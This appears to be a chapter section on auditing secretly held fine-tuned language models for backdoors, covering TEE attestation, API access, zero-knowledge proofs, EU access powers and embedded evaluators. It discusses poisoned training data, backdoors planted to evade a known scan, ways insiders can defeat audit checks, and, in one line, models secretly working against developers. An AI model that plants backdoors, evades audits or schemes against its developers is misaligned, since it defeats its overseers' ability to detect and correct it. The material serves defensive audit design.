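Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a TEE to protect secrets on both sides. The provider hides its weights from the auditor. The auditor hides its tests from the provider, which could otherwise train the model to pass them. An audit has four steps:

1. The auditor agrees on a test program and test data with a regulator.
2. The TEE starts from published software and creates an encryption key. An attestation shows both sides that the key belongs to this TEE.
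3. The provider sends its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends its encrypted program and data.
4. The TEE runs the program in a closed-off environment and releases a single overall result. It signs this result together with the hashes of the model, program and data, and publishes the signed statement in a public log.

The auditor learns only the result, so a dishonest test program could leak information mainly through that result. A pass or fail reveals one bit. A list of 20 suspicious tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry about 312 bits, or 39 bytes, while an 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes. The provider can keep this leak small by limiting the length of the result and the number of audits.

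Both sides have to trust the maker of the TEE, which was Amazon in the prototype. They could repeat the audit on TEEs from several makers, so that an outsider would need to trust only one of the makers to believe the result. But the weights would then leak if any one of the TEEs were broken.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the prototype with Llama 3.1 8B on three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic chat. The TEE had no GPU and little memory, so they ran a 4-bit version of the model inside it.

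| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No TEE, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The TEE run cost 2.2 times as much as the same run on an unprotected CPU. The paper also reports a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but by its own prices that is the ratio for the unprotected CPU, and the TEE run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a GPU TEE to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

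Some weight scans would need far less computation than these benchmarks because they generate no text. The 20-number LoRA detector reads adapter matrices from one layer, which take up about half a megabyte at the sizes used earlier. A scan that subtracts the base model needs two checkpoints, but it can load one pair of matrices at a time. WeightWatch is more demanding because it has to monitor every request while the model runs.

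### An API that returns more than text

A provider could instead extend its API so that auditors can request activations, gradients or the output of a test they have written. Casper and colleagues call this *de facto white-box* access if the auditor can run any white-box test but can't copy the weights. They also describe a version where the auditor develops the test on a mock model and submits it to run on the real one.

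An auditor with gradients could run a guided search for triggers, but detailed answers can give the weights away. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a secret matrix W, and the API returns both x and the product:

x = (1, 0) gives Wx = (6, 8)

x = (1, 1) gives Wx = (6.8, 7.4)

The first product is the first column of W. Subtracting it from the second product gives the second column, (0.8, −0.6), so the auditor has the whole matrix. A matrix with 4,096 columns requires 4,096 independent inputs, and a few long prompts could supply them, because every token has its own activation. Rounding would make the copy slightly inexact.

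The provider can return summaries instead, such as the cosine similarity between an activation and a suspect direction. Casper and colleagues propose letting developers object to particular requests and having someone rule on the objections. They regard designing an API that is both safe and flexible enough as an unsolved problem.

They also point out that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a serious security risk. For a LoRA fine-tune, the provider might therefore release only the adapter, which cannot generate text without the base model. The firm could then compute the 20 numbers itself. It would still need the 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration, and only the provider can train those on a secret base model.

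An extended API relies on the provider for all the evidence. The provider could compute the activations with a clean model and answer customers with a different one. It also sees every request, so it may recognise the audit.

### Auditors on the provider's premises

An auditor who works at the provider's offices can run any of the scans and follow up on an odd result, which a fixed program in a TEE can't do. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection visits to nuclear facilities.

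OpenAI tried such an arrangement between July 21 and August 11, 2026, though to review its system for monitoring AI agents rather than a model's weights. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one person. Both had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

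These rules keep files inside the building, but auditors can still remember what they saw. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what* reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own staff may be the greater risk, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

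A client who reads the findings has to trust the auditor's competence and independence, as well as the provider's redactions. The auditor relies on the provider's computers and has to make sure that the file being examined is the one in use.

### A scan with a proof

The provider could also run the scan itself and give the auditor a zero-knowledge proof of the result. The auditor would learn the result and nothing else about the weights, and would not have to trust any hardware.

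A singular value decomposition suits this approach because it is much easier to check than to compute. The provider supplies the singular values and directions and proves that they multiply back to the weight difference ΔW, and that the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. These conditions are all matrix products, so Freivalds' algorithm can check them with little computation, with a small allowance for rounding. Schnabl and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own method, but they are referring to proofs of inference, whereas a scan that reads only the weights involves no forward pass.

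The drawback is that the provider must know which scan to run. Khilar's experiments showed that an attacker who knows a scan's statistic can plant a backdoor that evades it. The auditor should therefore name the scan only after the provider has committed to the weights. This works best the first time, because a dishonest provider could prepare its next model for the same scan. A TEE can keep the test program secret for longer.

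### Connecting the audit to the endpoint

An audit of one checkpoint doesn't help the support firm if the provider serves another. Schnabl and colleagues address this by serving the model from a TEE too. The TEE downloads the signed audit statement from the public log, hashes the weights the provider loads, and stops if the hashes differ. Every answer then comes with a signed statement covering the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer. A provider that does not want to serve from a TEE could instead prove that a sample of its answers came from weights with the same hash.

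Matching the hashes is awkward when the provider changes the file after training. The provider may merge the LoRA adapter into the base weights or quantize the result, and even a harmless conversion produces a new hash. In *Attestable Audits*, a TEE can quantize the model and sign the hashes from before and after. This proves that one file came from the other, but not that they behave alike. The 4-bit and 16-bit models in the table differ by 7.5 percentage points on the knowledge test, although different context lengths explain part of that gap. A careful auditor would scan the weight difference before quantization, because quantization adds rounding errors, and test the behaviour of the version customers will use.

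The signed statement also has to cover any instruction that the provider adds to the prompt, because the hash covers only the weights.

### The support firm's audit from start to finish

Suppose the provider agrees to every check but keeps its weights secret. Before training, it publishes the hash of the base model. The firm hashes its 10,000 dialogues, and both sides sign a record of the two hashes and the settings.

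The provider then trains for 200 steps and seals its records. The firm picks ten steps at random, and a TEE on the provider's side replays them. The last record contains the hash of the finished checkpoint. A TEE loads the checkpoint with that hash, along with the base model, and runs the auditor's scan on the difference between the two. Once the chatbot is in use, the firm picks random answers from its own chat logs, and a TEE checks that they came from the scanned checkpoint.

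| Link in the chain | An attack it stops | An attack it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the base model and the data | The provider changes its account of what it trained on after a problem comes to light | The contractor's sixty dialogues, which are already in the file |
| Replay of ten training steps | The provider skips half the training | An insider edits the weights between two steps, which ten checks miss 95 percent of the time |
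| Scan of the committed checkpoint | Poisoned dialogues that leave the kind of trace the scan looks for | A backdoor in the base model, which cancels out in the subtraction |
| Check of sampled answers | The provider serves the plain base model to save money | An insider uses another checkpoint for one chosen request in a million |

The scan is the only link that could expose the contractor. Suppose it finds a backdoor like this one 40 percent of the time, a figure chosen purely for illustration. Against an insider who packs sixty poisoned dialogues into two batches, the ten replayed steps succeed with a probability of 9.8 percent. If the two checks are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes the insider is

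1 − 0.902 × 0.6 = 0.459

For the contractor, the chance stays at 40 percent however many steps the firm replays.

How many answers the firm must check depends on how the provider cheats. AFTUNE, the system by Jin and colleagues that could supply the training and answer checks, recomputes one group of layers per answer. A different checkpoint will usually differ in every group, so checking one is enough. But if an insider tampers with only one of eight groups, on 10 percent of answers, each check has a 1.25 percent chance of finding it. The firm then needs about 240 checks for a 95 percent chance of detecting the tampering, compared with about 30 if all eight groups are altered on those answers. At 16-bit precision, the tampering might stay within the allowed rounding error. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the TEE itself from their threat model, so a provider that can forge attestations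 could defeat every TEE check in the chain.

If the scan flags a possible backdoor, a full replay would help the firm tell whether it came from the provider or from the firm's own file.

### The European Commission's power to request access

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose AI models, either to check whether a provider complies with the act when the documents the Office has received are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses access may be fined.

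The wording leaves open whether the Commission could demand the weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, settles this by allowing access to extend to the weights, the servers that host the model and the system's state during a conversation, which evaluators may inspect and modify. Access may include every level that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the provider to study the tests.

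In principle, this access is enough for every scan described so far. But only the Commission has this power, so a client cannot use it to have its own chatbot examined. Article 92 refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and does not mention versions that a provider fine-tunes for one customer. A support chatbot is also unlikely to pose a systemic risk. The firm's best option may be to complain. The regulation provides for proceedings that begin with a complaint from a "downstream provider", a business that builds on someone else's model. If the firm qualifies, the Commission might investigate the provider, but the firm would not gain access to the weights. The firm could still benefit if the Commission evaluated the base model, because the firm's own scan can't find a backdoor there.

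### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators are supposed to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic named Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. The Commission has to consider such ties when it appoints an expert, but the pledges are voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic has since said it is also giving a team from METR the same kind of access.

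OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms at length. METR will examine checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will have access to selected checkpoints and training data, and will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its work is the closest of the four to the scans discussed here. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

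Critics say this falls short of the pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

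The objections are fair when measured against the September promise, but even full employee-like access might not help the support firm. OpenAI's announced assessments cover its own models, training runs and safety tests, but not models it has fine-tuned for customers. Anthropic's wording about how it deploys models is broad enough to include fine-tuning for customers, but the company has not settled its standards for access and reporting.

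A client that wants an audit of its private fine-tuned model has to negotiate one with the provider, preferably before training begins. The provider can hash and scan a finished checkpoint at any time, but an auditor can replay the training only if the provider saved and sealed the records during training.
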